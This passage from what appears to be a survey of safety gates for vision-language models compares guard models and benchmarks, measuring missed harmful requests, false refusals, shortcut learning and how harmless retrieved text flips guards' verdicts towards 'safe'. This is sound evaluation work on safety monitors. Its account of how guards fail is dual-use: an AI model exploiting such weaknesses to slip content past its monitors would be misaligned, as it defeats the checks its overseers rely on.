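Here s is the model's score for blocking and m is the gap the developers want between the two scores. The loss is zero once the strict policy's score exceeds the permissive policy's by at least m. A guard that gives the image the same score under both policies has a loss of m, even if it recognises accurately what the image shows.

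This comparison matters more than the extra data. The average F1 score over the two halves is 76.9% with the pair loss. When Song and colleagues removed that loss but kept the extra prompts, the average fell to 59.2%, below the 72.9% after the first stage alone.

On held-out policies, the second stage reduces misses from about 55% to 39% but raises false positives from about 11% to 21%. On familiar policies, it lowers the shift score from 83.1% to 73.8%. An operator whose policies rarely change might therefore prefer the first-stage model.

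Nearly two thirds of the remaining misses on held-out policies come from the identity-check rule in the passport example. PolicyShiftGuard-7B got 23 of the 150 items for this rule right (15.3%), while Gemini 3 Flash got 92.0%. These items seem to be ordinary pictures that the rule should block, since a model that never blocked anything got none of them right. Every privacy policy in the training data lists things to block, but the identity check names the only thing to allow, and the guard apparently passes a holiday snapshot because it detects nothing private in it. The held-out shift score of 70.4% does not reflect this failure because it counts only images that should pass under one prompt and fail under another.

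Both papers also tested whether written reasoning helps, and their results differ. SingGuard's slow mode is about two percentage points more accurate than its fast mode on changed rules. A version of PolicyShiftGuard that Song and colleagues trained to reason first reached an average F1 score of 64.6%, compared with 76.9% for the version that answers directly. However, they trained the two versions differently in the second stage, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Reasoning did help Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model they had not trained, raising its shift score from 18.6% to 29.8%, but each verdict then took about 13 seconds instead of 0.12.

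### Changing the examples instead of the rules

An operator can also update a gate with labelled examples, which are useful when a rule is hard to put into words. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early text-only system of this kind, developed at Meta. For each prompt, the system retrieves the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones, with a short explanation of each. A fine-tuned language model then compares the prompt with all four and gives a verdict. Because the system always retrieves both kinds, it does not compare a harmless prompt on a sensitive subject only with unsafe examples, whereas EchoSafe's notes for such a prompt can all be warnings.

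To correct a mistake, the operator adds examples to the library. Chen and colleagues estimate that this takes minutes to hours, compared with days to weeks for retraining. They tested this approach on prompts unlike the training data and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. The system scored 0.229 with the original library of 7,050 examples and 0.791 after they added up to 1,691 examples from outside sources, with no change to the model.

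That is a large gain, but the new examples came from the same datasets as the test prompts, so they were about as relevant as examples can be. The unsafe prompts also came from one collection and the safe ones were captions from another, so retrieval might partly have matched prompts by the style of their collection instead of by whether they were safe. The area under the curve does not show the false positives and misses at the threshold an operator would choose, so the effect on false refusals is unclear.

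### Verdicts that change when they should not

A gate that responds to its reference material can also respond to material that should make no difference. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on text alone in five guards: three versions of Llama Guard and two GPT-oss models prompted to act as guards. Each guard judged each of 6,795 harmful requests twice, once without added text and once with five passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The passages were harmless, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

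On average, 10.9% of the verdicts flipped, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the guard. About 72% of the flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, which for these requests means a miss. When the guards checked finished answers instead, 8.4% of verdicts flipped, although the answers were identical in both conditions. She and colleagues examined 150 of those flips by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

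The pattern was reversed for 1,569 harmless requests from over-refusal tests. About 14% of the verdicts flipped, and two thirds of these flips corrected a false positive. The added text seems to push guards towards a verdict of "safe" whether or not the request is harmless. An evaluator who measured only false refusals would conclude that retrieval had improved the guard.

One passage caused much of the effect, and further passages added little. Passages chosen at random also caused flips, though usually somewhat fewer when the guards were checking answers. The remedies that She and colleagues tried helped only slightly. More reasoning reduced the flip rate of the larger GPT-oss model by about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for answers. An instruction to ignore the passages reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five guards it increased the share of flips on harmful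 requests that went from right to wrong.

None of these tests included images, and Wikipedia passages are not rules or precedents that a guard is supposed to follow. The results still suggest testing any gate that retrieves material by replacing that material with irrelevant material of the same length and counting how many verdicts change. Without that comparison, an evaluator can't tell whether a change in the refusal rate came from the content of a rule or merely from the presence of extra text. EchoSafe's results point to this problem, because randomly chosen notes gave most of the benefit of relevant ones.

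Irrelevant rules can interfere in the same way. *SingGuard* reports that checking content against one category of rules at a time was more reliable than putting every category in a single prompt, where unrelated rules led to missed violations. To avoid running the model once per category, SingGuard packs all checks into one pass and prevents the model from using one category's text while judging another. With 30 active rules, this made the smallest SingGuard model more than five times faster on multimodal input. *SingGuard* gives no accuracy figures for this arrangement, and each separate check adds another chance of a false positive, as each separate region does in COMIC.

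## Crossed tests: whether a gate uses both the image and the request

A gate can reach the correct verdict without using both the image and the request. Suppose a user sends a photograph of a spoiled dish and asks how to serve it, and the gate refuses. It may have connected the request with the state of the food, or it may refuse whenever spoiled food appears. In the second case, it would also refuse a harmless request to describe the same dish. A gate that uses only the wording would treat "How should I serve this?" the same way whether the food is fresh or spoiled.

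The example comes from *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, November 2026), an audit of five public benchmarks meant to test safety in context. In all five, the images alone were enough to predict much of the labelling.

### Shortcuts in five benchmarks

Most results are reported as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

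A crude classifier that used only simple colour statistics from each image scored 0.89 on part of MOSSBench, 0.99 on VLGuard and 1.00 on MMSafeAware. A gate could therefore do very well on MMSafeAware without recognising any objects in the images.

Colour helped little on VSCBench and MSSBench, where the same classifier reached only 0.59. For these, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues trained probes, simple linear classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input. They used the states of Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B at the image tokens. Both models receive the image before the request, and each token can draw only on earlier ones, so these states contain no information about the request. The probes still scored 0.88 to 0.90 at ranking cases with unseen images. In 12 of 16 comparisons, probes that could also use the request did no better than probes trained without it, and the largest gain was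 under 0.02.

MSSBench's construction explains this result. Each of its 578 images appears with several requests, but always with the same label. A model that treated every hazardous scene as unsafe, whatever the user requested, could get a perfect score. EchoSafe's MSSBench scores therefore cannot show that the model took the request into account.

Keeping the photograph fixed and changing the request does not ensure that a gate must use both, because the wording alone can be enough to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues collected 198 photographs from MOSSBench, each paired with one harmless and one harmful request, so the image alone could not separate the two. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe given a plain grey canvas instead of the photograph scored 0.96, slightly above the 0.94 of a probe given the real picture. Obvious danger words were not the main cause. After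 the researchers removed every pair containing a term from an 80-word list, probes without the photograph still scored 0.97 to 0.98 on the remaining 133 pairs.

### Crossing two scenes with two requests

To block both shortcuts, a test has to vary the image and the request together. In the food example, that gives four cases:

| | "Describe this dish" | "How should I serve this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | Safe | Safe |
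| Spoiled food | Safe | Unsafe |

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues built 600 such groups from 300 MSSBench chat cases. Each case supplied a safe scene, a hazardous scene and two requests to act. The researchers added requests to describe the picture from a bank of eight. They then counted how often a probe scored the one unsafe pairing of image and request highest in its group.

A probe that reads only the request gives both "serve" cases the same score. It can rule out the two requests for a description but can't distinguish fresh food from spoiled, so it is right at most half the time. A probe that reads only the image can't distinguish the two requests about spoiled food, so its limit is also 50%.

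AUROC over the whole test is a weaker safeguard. A probe that recognises requests to act, but ignores the picture, ranks the unsafe case above both descriptions and ties with the other request to act. A tie counts as half:

(1 + 1 + ½) ÷ 3 = 5/6, or about 0.83

A gate could reach an AUROC of 0.83 on this test without using the image, so that score does not show that the gate uses both the image and the request.

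Probes that read a middle layer at the end of the prompt, after the model has processed both the image and the request, ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% for SmolVLM2. A simple gate could therefore read information about both the scene and the user's intent from these models' internal activations.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues also processed each image without its request and each request without its image, then joined the two sets of hidden states. Probes on the joined states reached 93.0% and 85.9%, only 2.8 and 7.1 percentage points lower than when the models processed both inputs together. The results from processing them together therefore do not mean that the models represented how the image and request were related.

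A gate can produce such results by simple addition, with one point for a hazardous scene and one for a request to act. The unsafe case gets two points, and the other three get one, one and zero. This rule ranks every group correctly without connecting the action to the hazard.

The same rule would fail on a photograph of a fresh loaf beside a bowl of mouldy fruit. If the user asks how to slice the bread, the case gets one point for the hazard in the scene and another because the user wants to act, even though the request is harmless. The crossed test has no case like this, because every request to act in it is unsafe in the hazardous scene. It would therefore miss the kind of false refusal that COMIC risks when a user highlights a harmless paragraph on a page that also contains directions for an explosive. Adding a harmless request to act in the hazardous scene to each group would help expose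 such errors.

The results also depend on which layer the probe uses. At the last layer measured, accuracy fell to 83.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and to 55.6% for SmolVLM2, which is barely above the highest accuracy possible from one input alone. The small bank of descriptions may also have made the test easier, since a probe could learn to recognise eight stock phrases. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues did not test any published guard model on the crossed groups, so it is unknown how well such guards would do.

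### From a readable signal to a usable gate

A gate also needs a threshold. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues set each probe's threshold to flag about 5% of safe requests, then measured recall on images not used to train it. They used the image-only probes because including the request had barely improved the results on these benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark | AUROC | Unsafe requests flagged | Safe requests flagged |
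|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VSCBench | 0.89 | 41.3% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MSSBench | 0.90 | 29.9% | 2.2% |
| SmolVLM2 | VSCBench | 0.88 | 34.9% | 2.4% |
| SmolVLM2 | MSSBench | 0.88 | 40.3% | 6.7% |

Thus, 59% to 70% of the unsafe requests went undetected despite an AUROC near 0.9. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag far more harmless requests than an operator could accept.

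These modest figures come from splitting the data into training and test items by image. When the researchers split it by request instead, 58.5% of the MSSBench records shared an image with a record in another part of the data, and recall for Qwen3-VL-8B appeared to be 88.0%, almost three times the figure for unseen images.

The probes did much worse when trained on one benchmark and tested on the other. AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. Thresholds set on MSSBench flagged 55% to 80% of the safe requests in VSCBench. Resetting the threshold with labelled safe examples from the new benchmark brought false positives back to about 5%, but average recall was then only 6% to 14%. Moving the threshold cannot correct a probe that scores harmless requests above harmful ones, because it leaves their ranking unchanged.

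### A detector and its missing test case

*Reading, Not Manipulating* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, October 2026) reports much better results from another simple classifier. It works with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. A router scores the experts to decide which ones to use. The classifier reads these scores, called router logits, at the last token of the prompt. If it classifies the request as unsafe, the system returns a fixed refusal.

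They trained and tested it on HoliSafe, a benchmark that labels the image, the text and their combination separately. The first row of the table gives false refusals, and the other rows give attack success rates.

| Image / text / together | Qwen3-VL-30B, no detector | With detector | Kimi-VL, no detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe / safe / safe | 3.0% | 5.5% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Safe / safe / unsafe | 50.5% | 2.0% | 97.0% | 1.0% |
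| Safe / unsafe / unsafe | 15.0% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 0.5% |
| Unsafe / safe / unsafe | 84.5% | 14.5% | 93.0% | 13.5% |
| Unsafe / unsafe / unsafe | 15.0% | 0.0% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| **Average error** | 33.6% | 4.4% | 67.8% | 5.4% |

The second row is the most impressive, because neither the image nor the text is unsafe alone. But the detector may have learned to recognize this group of examples rather than to combine the two inputs. When Yang and colleagues left the group out of training, the attack success rate on it rose from 2% to 32%. When they left out unsafe images with safe text, the rate on those rose from 14.5% to 83.4%. These increases matter to operators because attackers may use combinations that aren't in the training set.

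The table also has no row for alarming material that is harmless in combination, such as an image of spoiled food with a request to describe it. HoliSafe counts every combination with an unsafe image or unsafe text as unsafe. A rule that flagged a request whenever either part looked unsafe would therefore get the last three combinations right and cause no false refusals in the first. The published false refusal rates come only from requests with nothing alarming in them, which should be the easiest to let through.

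The detector also cut attack success to zero on two outside benchmarks, MISHard and MM-SafetyBench. Neither included safe requests, so a detector that flagged everything unfamiliar would have done equally well. MMMU gives better evidence because its exam-style questions are harmless. Accuracy on it fell from 43.0% to 41.5% for Qwen3-VL and from 43.0% to 37.0% for Kimi-VL. Kimi-VL lost 14% of its correct answers, about what a false refusal rate of 12% would produce. Some of the loss may be due to chance, since the models sampled their answers at random.

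Yang and colleagues' scoring could exaggerate the benefit. They recognised refusals mainly by matching set phrases, which easily catches the detector's fixed refusal but might count an answer that warned the user in other words as a successful attack. They describe 1,000 test items per combination but may have used fewer. All the detector's rates in the table for individual combinations are multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit 200 items. With 200, the 5.5% false refusal rate would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 10%.

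In one of their comparisons, a system prompt that told Qwen3-VL to assess only the image raised false refusals from 3% to 56.5%, while a prompt to assess the image and text together raised them to just 4.5%. Kimi-VL refused 1% of safe requests with either prompt.

### Putting the picture into words

A wrong verdict may likewise mean that the model failed to connect the image with the request, or that it understood both and misjudged the risk. In *CSR-Bench*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to separate these causes by removing the picture but keeping its content. For the items on harmful requests, harmless requests and social bias, about a quarter of the benchmark, they use Gemini to merge the image and request into one sentence. For the spoiled dish, that might be "How should I serve this stew, which has mould on it?" The grey canvas, by contrast, also removes the information in the photograph.

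The benchmark has 7,405 image–text pairs, including 296 harmless requests with sensitive wording. Liu and colleagues give the difference between the two scores:

Gap = score with image and text − score with text alone

A negative gap means the model handles the same situation worse when part of it is in a picture. On harmful requests, 12 of the 13 models with published gaps did worse with the picture, and the gaps ranged from −13.8 to +4.7 percentage points. On harmless requests, all 13 did worse, by 1.0 to 19.6 points.

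Most of these models therefore refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. A change in caution would normally improve one of these results and worsen the other. When both get worse, the likelier explanation is that the model is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. However, the rewriting may account for part of the gap, because a sentence that mentions the mould singles out the important detail, which the model would otherwise have to find for itself.

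Qwen3-VL-8B is an exception on harmful requests. It handled 70.3% of them correctly with the picture and about 70.5% with the facts in writing instead, a gap of only −0.2 points. Better vision would therefore probably not fix many of the remaining 30%.

Qwen3-VL-8B's 70.3% was the highest score on harmful requests among the 16 models tested, but its 63.1% on harmless requests was the lowest. Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.6% on harmful requests and 93.4% on harmless ones. Gemini 3 Pro ranks higher when both scores are combined, with a harmonic mean of 77.8% against 66.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B. The harmonic mean is only a rough comparison because the harmful and harmless requests are not matched pairs. These figures measure the models' own refusals, without a separate gate.

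### JudiAct and its quartets

The crossed groups built from MSSBench all follow one pattern, in which a request to act is unsafe if the scene is hazardous. JudiBench, which He and colleagues published in November 2026 with their guard model, JudiAct, has more varied groups. They call each group of two images and two requests a quartet.

One quartet uses two close-up pictures of a lifting sling, one with visible damage. In the first request, the user wants to hoist a crate with it. In the second, the user wants it for a lesson with no load. The combination is risky only when the user wants to lift with the visibly damaged sling. If f is 1 for a risky combination and 0 otherwise, the following formula gives the interaction between image and request:

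Δ = (f for damaged, lifting − f for damaged, lesson) − (f for other, lifting − f for other, lesson)

Here Δ = (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. A nonzero Δ means that changing the request affects the risk differently for the two images, so a guard has to use both the image and the request.

The correct action for both lifting requests is to warn, because the second picture shows only part of the sling and the user should check the rest. A guard that ignored the damage could still choose the right action for both, so He et al. score the risk label separately from the action.

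JudiAct, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-4B, writes three short notes before it decides. The *source fact* records what the image or user establishes, such as torn fibres in the sling. The *condition* records anything that limits the help or needs checking, such as the requirement that damaged gear not carry a load until a competent person has assessed it. The *rule link* connects the facts to a written rule. The model then reads these notes with the original input and all the rules, fills in its risk labels, and chooses to allow, warn, review or refuse.

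Part of its training compares related cases. Suppose that case 1 is risky and case 2 is not, and let s be the model's score for a label:

Right = s₁(risky) + s₂(safe)

Swapped = s₁(safe) + s₂(risky)

Loss = −log [e^Right ÷ (e^Right + e^Swapped)]

If the model becomes more cautious and raises its "risky" score equally for both cases, both sums rise by the same amount and the loss doesn't change. The model can reduce the loss only by telling the two cases apart.

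Two human annotators labeled each item independently, and they chose the same action for 85.5% of 27,819 items. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance with a maximum of 1, was 0.755. Over a third of the disagreements were between allowing and warning. One annotator allowed what the other refused in only 82 items.

### What the gains consist of

JudiAct has an F1 score of 52.74% for judging the risk of the image and request together, averaged over three labels (risky, not risky and uncertain). Its base model scores 5.97%. That gap overstates how much JudiAct learned about combining the two inputs, because the base model answered "uncertain" for 389 of the 480 image–request combinations in the quartets with settled labels.

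Each model's underlying probabilities give a fairer comparison. In the 60 quartets where image and request interact, He and colleagues found that these probabilities moved in the right direction 78% of the time for JudiAct and 65% for the base model. JudiAct got all four risk labels right in 39 of 120 quartets, and the base model in one.

Better risk labels did not always lead to better actions. In the 60 quartets where image and request interact, JudiAct chose all four actions correctly in 20, compared with 18 for its base model and 22 for the larger Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen3-VL-8B benefited from allowing most requests, because allowing was the right action in 63% of these cases. In the other 60 quartets, JudiAct chose all four correctly in 29, compared with 9 for its base model and 12 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

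A separate set of 170 pairs of image–request cases shows a similar trade-off. JudiAct and its base model each chose both actions correctly in 83 pairs, and a guard that allowed everything would have got 81 right. JudiAct did much better than its base model on the 89 pairs in which at least one case called for a warning, review or refusal (31 correct against 6), but worse on the 81 pairs in which both cases were harmless (52 against 77).

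JudiAct's notes seem to have little effect on which action it chooses. Its F1 score for requests, averaged over the four actions, is 75.3%, compared with 43.8% for the base model. A version trained only to choose actions reached 73.8%. Removing the rule link from the finished model's notes lowered the score by 1.3 points, and removing the source fact lowered it by 0.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the labelled actions, although the notes may still help a person check a decision.

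JudiAct also scored 70.18% under rule changes, compared with 17.71% for Qwen3-VL-8B. This score is the average of an F1 score for judging whether a rule requires intervention and the share of rule-change pairs in which the model got both actions right. The pair measure uses 24 pairs, of which JudiAct got 20 right and Qwen3-VL-8B got 4. The gap is large even for a small test, but it is much weaker evidence than results from the 2,000 rule-change items used for SingGuard.

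### JudiAct's false refusals

Two guard models, JudiAct and GuardReasoner-Omni-7B, were each placed in front of Qwen3-VL-4B. On MM-SafetyBench, JudiAct reduced attack success from 40.78% to 25.30%, and GuardReasoner-Omni reduced it to 26.20%. But on MM-SafetyBench++, the paired version of the benchmark, contextual correctness was 78.3% with no guard, 82.3% with JudiAct and 21.0% with GuardReasoner-Omni.

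Whether JudiAct refuses too much depends on the test and on how warnings are counted. The 170 pairs included 119 distinct cases that it should have allowed. It withheld help in three of them (2.5%), compared with five for its base model, but added a needless warning to 35 others. Those users would still get an answer, so these are not false refusals in the usual sense. However, JudiAct did not block reliably, choosing "refuse" for only 11 of the 29 cases that it should have refused.

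Other tests show a larger drawback. The table gives the share of cases handled correctly when JudiAct checks requests before the model answers. XSTest is a text-only benchmark whose safe questions sound dangerous.

| Test | Safe, no guard | Safe, JudiAct | Unsafe, no guard | Unsafe, JudiAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 96.4% | 81.2% | 75.0% | 95.5% |
| MSSBench, chat | 96.5% | 95.8% | 29.3% | 30.5% |
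| MSSBench, embodied | 97.6% | 69.0% | 5.5% | 63.4% |

On XSTest, GuardReasoner-VL-7B did better than JudiAct on both kinds of question, at 89.6% and 96.5%, so JudiAct's extra mistakes on safe questions were not necessary for blocking unsafe ones. JudiAct made almost no difference on the MSSBench chat cases.

JudiAct has a much larger effect on the embodied cases. The d′ rose from about 0.39 to 0.84, so the system became better at telling safe cases from unsafe ones, but it mishandled nearly a third of the safe instructions. When JudiAct checked finished answers instead, the share of safe instructions handled correctly fell to 36.6%. The improvement on unsafe cases is also weak evidence that JudiAct combines image and request, since a guard can recognise MSSBench's unsafe cases from the images alone.

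### Asking for more evidence instead of blocking

COMIC blocks a request when it cannot read the image well enough. JudiAct's rules require "review" rather than an automatic refusal when the evidence, the user's intent or the user's authority is unclear. Review is the better response to a poor photograph of a harmless page, because a clearer picture could show that the page is harmless.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a gate cannot confidently classify 100 requests, of which 90 are harmless. Blocking them all causes 90 false refusals. Now suppose the gate instead prompts users for a better picture, 80% of the harmless users send one, and the gate then classifies those requests correctly. Then 72 of the harmless users get an answer and 18 do not. If two of the ten users with harmful requests send a misleading second picture that gets past the gate, prompting has prevented 72 false refusals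 but allowed two cases of unsafe compliance. An operator might reject that tradeoff for requests about weapons.

Review is harder to justify when the missing fact is the user's purpose or authority. A new photograph gives the gate more evidence, but anyone can type "I have permission". Unless the operator can check the claim, the main effect of review may be that attackers learn what to write. Delay can also cause harm, as it would for the user looking for a lift in a burning building.

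The published results do not show how review would work in a conversation. He and colleagues tested one fixed message asking for the relevant circumstances and authorization, and left exchanges with user replies for later work. The first response is therefore much like a refusal to the user, and it does not identify what is missing. JudiAct could make a more specific request using the condition note it already produces, which is meant to record the missing fact. If the label on a fire extinguisher is illegible, for example, it could ask for a clearer picture of the label.

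JudiAct would also have to choose review at the right times, but its F1 score for review is 61.3% on requests, the lowest of the four actions. A proper test would let users answer the question, then count how many harmless requests end in useful help and how many harmful ones get through on the second attempt.

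## Comparing gates that act before, during and after the answer

COMIC forwards or refuses a request before the model writes anything. Oaphy and colleagues want the decision made that early because a filter on the finished answer acts only after the model has interpreted the image and perhaps used a tool. Li and Zhan argue that early decisions cause false refusals, because a gate that checks only the request has to treat it as if it will get the worst possible answer.

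Suppose a user sends a photograph of a padlock and asks how to open it without the key. The model might recommend a locksmith, or it might explain how to pick the lock. An early gate has to allow or refuse the request before the model has produced either answer, while a later gate can block the lock-picking instructions and still allow the locksmith recommendation.

### OutGuard: judging the answer from hidden states

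OutGuard uses the hidden states that a model produces while it writes. For training, five language models voted on whether each complete answer was harmful. Usually only a few words in a harmful answer carry the harm, so the classifier has a problem like that of finding a few diseased tiles in a large medical slide. It treats the answer as a collection of tokens and learns how much weight to give each one:

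z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_N h_N

Here hᵢ is the hidden state of token i at one layer of the model, and aᵢ is its weight, with all weights adding up to 1. A linear classifier turns z into a probability of harm. The training objective also favors putting most of the weight on a few tokens, and a contrastive term makes the most heavily weighted tokens resemble each other and differ from the rest. Li and Zhan train one classifier per layer, keep those that do well on validation data (18 layers for LLaVA-1.6) and combine their predictions by voting.

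OutGuard needs no second call to a large model because the hidden states it uses come from the same pass that generates the answer. Its decision takes 0.21 seconds on average. The published algorithm uses the states of every token in the generated text before releasing or blocking that text, although Li and Zhan describe OutGuard as predicting harm before the answer is complete. The user therefore has to wait for the whole answer, and a blocked request uses as much computation as an answered one.

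The table gives results for LLaVA-1.6. The familiar test uses the same three datasets as training: GQA (ordinary questions about photographs), AdvBench and SafeBench. The unseen test combines MM-Vet and MM-SafetyBench. "Harmless blocked" is the share of exchanges with a harmless answer that the gate stopped.

| Gate | Familiar: harmful missed | Familiar: harmless blocked | Unseen: harmful missed | Unseen: harmless blocked | XSTest: harmless blocked |
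|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetector | 6.3% | 70.6% | 15.4% | 75.4% | 74.0% |
| LoD | 0.3% | 62.5% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 88.4% |
| ProGuard | 18.7% | 64.8% | 19.1% | 68.4% | 77.6% |
| LoD-PP | 9.5% | 11.2% | 12.2% | 27.9% | 70.8% |
| OutGuard | 5.5% | 7.5% | 2.1% | 20.8% | 58.4% |

On Qwen 3.5, OutGuard missed 1.2% of the harmful answers in the familiar test and 2.6% in the unseen one. It blocked 6.3% of the harmless exchanges in the familiar test, 25.6% in the unseen one, and 63.2% of those from XSTest.

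The familiar test makes LoD look far worse than it may be. The full dataset has 1,347 exchanges with harmless answers, but only 500 of them began with a harmless request. In the other 847, the user asked for something harmful and the model refused or gave a warning. A perfect request gate would block all 847 and none of the 500, and Li and Zhan's measure would give it an over-refusal rate of:

847 ÷ 1,347 = 62.9%

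LoD's rate is 62.5%. If the test portion has the same mix as the full dataset, LoD may have made almost no false refusals in the ordinary sense.

The timing of the gates does not explain the results well either. LoD and HiddenDetector also read hidden states, and Li and Zhan class ProGuard as a check on finished output. The training labels matter more. LoD-PP is LoD's classifier retrained on OutGuard's data and labels, and that change alone closes 51 of the 55 percentage points between LoD and OutGuard on the familiar test. So most of OutGuard's advantage on that test comes from learning to predict harmful answers instead of harmful requests.

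XSTest gives the clearest measure of false refusals, because Li and Zhan took only harmless requests from it, adding a generated picture to each. OutGuard did better than its rivals but still blocked more than half of these requests, including questions that only sound dangerous, such as "how do I kill a process". A model with JudiAct in front of it mishandled 19% of XSTest's safe questions, but those had no added pictures. OutGuard's harmless training requests were everyday questions about photographs, so few of them contained alarming wording. Li and Zhan suggest that broader training data would help.

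### One filter in several positions

An evaluator has to move the same filter and keep everything else fixed to isolate the effect of a gate's position. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) did this for text in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*. They sent 1,250 prompts to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 and applied Microsoft's moderation filter to the prompt, the answer or both. People then labelled the results. An answer counted as useful if the user saw it and it was safe and relevant.

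| Filter applied to | Useful answers | Harmful answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.0% | 3.68% |
| Prompt only | 47.8% | 1.28% |
| Answer only | 85.7% | 2.40% |
| Prompt and answer | 45.8% | 0.96% |
| Answer, with rewriting | 95.0% | 2.40% |

Filtering prompts instead of answers prevented 14 more harmful answers but produced 473 fewer useful ones. This is the best support for Li and Zhan's position, but some of the 473 were refusals of harmful prompts, because a refusal counts as useful if it gives a reason and offers a safe alternative. The prompts were also unusually risky. On ToxicChat, a public collection of mostly harmless prompts, filtering answers still did better, but the gap in usefulness was only about 8 points (92.6% against 84.3%).

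The result also depends on using a model that rarely gives harmful answers. Without a filter, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 gave harmful answers to only 46 of the 1,250 prompts. An operator using an old open model such as LLaVA-1.5, against which 59% of FigStep attacks succeeded, would rely on the answer filter far more often.

The last row shows an alternative to blocking. When the filter flags an answer, a second model rewrites it and the filter checks the new version. This cut blocked exchanges from 9.6% to 0.24% without exposing users to additional harmful answers, but Hu and colleagues found that some rewrites on subjects close to self-harm left out crisis resources.

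### SafeCoDe: changing the opening words

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, present a method that intervenes in the first few words of the answer. They started from the observation that models often decide whether to refuse without using the picture. For example, replacing every MSSBench image with a blank one barely changed the results for undefended LLaVA-1.6.

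Their method, SafeCoDe, first adds random noise to the image until its objects are hard to recognise. The model then scores possible next tokens twice, once with the real image and once with the noised one:

Contrast score = score with real image − 0.3 × score with noised image

A word that is likely whatever the picture shows loses more from this subtraction than one that depends on the picture, so the method should weaken refusals that come from the wording alone.

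SafeCoDe has GPT-4o describe the scene and judge whether the request is safe in it. It then raises the scores of words that typically begin a refusal, such as "sorry", if the verdict is "unsafe", and lowers them if it is "safe". The adjustment covers only the first five tokens, which usually determine whether a model refuses or answers. Because the verdict comes before any text, SafeCoDe contains a kind of input gate, but the verdict only makes a refusal more or less likely without deciding it.

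The tests cover both errors. MOSSBench measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that look risky. The MSSBench columns give the share of cases handled correctly.

| Model | Chat, unsafe | Chat, safe | Embodied, unsafe | Embodied, safe | MOSSBench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 2.5% | 99.5% | 1.1% | 100.0% | 7.3% |
| with SafeCoDe | 30.1% | 97.3% | 72.2% | 96.7% | 6.0% |
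| Idefics-9B | 5.5% | 97.0% | 2.9% | 97.6% | 18.3% |
| with SafeCoDe | 31.6% | 86.5% | 60.0% | 84.4% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.3% | 94.2% | 14.5% | 93.1% | 5.0% |
| with SafeCoDe | 13.6% | 96.5% | 47.8% | 91.1% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 12.8% | 95.3% | 11.1% | 94.4% | 23.7% |
| with SafeCoDe | 37.0% | 94.0% | 35.6% | 93.3% | 6.3% |

For every model, SafeCoDe caught more unsafe cases and refused fewer MOSSBench requests. This is unusual because most defences reduce one kind of error but increase the other. AdaShield's adaptive version, for example, raised Qwen2.5-VL's MOSSBench refusals from 5.0% to 27.7%. But with SafeCoDe, the models still mishandled 63% to 86% of the unsafe chat cases, and Idefics lost more than 10 points on the safe ones.

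SafeCoDe's two parts, a scene verdict and an image contrast, have different effects. On LLaVA-1.6, the verdict alone raised MOSSBench refusals from 7.3% to 11.3%, and adding the contrast lowered them to 6.0%. The model handled 56.7% of unsafe embodied cases with the verdict alone, compared with 27.5% with the contrast alone.

SafeCoDe's improvements for LLaVA-1.6 on embodied tasks are less certain than they look, because the scores with and without SafeCoDe probably cover different sets of cases. The 72.2% with SafeCoDe corresponds to 65 of 90 cases and cannot come from the benchmark's full 380, while the undefended 1.05% corresponds to 4 of 380. As with EchoSafe, good MSSBench scores also do not show that the method took the request into account.

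### Intent-Guided Safety Reasoning: stating the evidence first

A model may detect a hazard and then disregard it as it reasons. *Mitigating Safety Context Amnesia in Multimodal Reasoning Models via Intent-Guided Safety Reasoning* (Dong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a protest photograph that contains the word "HATE". When the user asked for catchy phrases to stand out at a gathering, GPT-4o identified the word but treated the request as ordinary creative writing. In two open reasoning models, attention to the risky part of an image fell by about two thirds between the first layer and the deepest one measured.

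Intent-Guided Safety Reasoning (IGSR) separates describing the evidence from acting on it. A fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-4B uses the image and request to write a structured statement containing a benign reading and a risky one, each with the visual details that support it. Before replying, the main model must repeat both and determine whether it can fulfil the request while avoiding the identified risk. If it can't, it refuses and cites the risk.

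IGSR uses the request to decide which parts of the scene matter without having to commit to one region, whereas COMIC's grounding step finds the region the user's words point to and scores the operation on it. IGSR could therefore combine materials in one box with quantities in another, which COMIC cannot do. Its question also suits the photograph of a fresh loaf beside mouldy fruit, because a person can slice the bread without touching the fruit. However, a written statement may not record which of two similar paragraphs "this" refers to, and IGSR has no equivalent of COMIC's grounding margin to flag the ambiguity.

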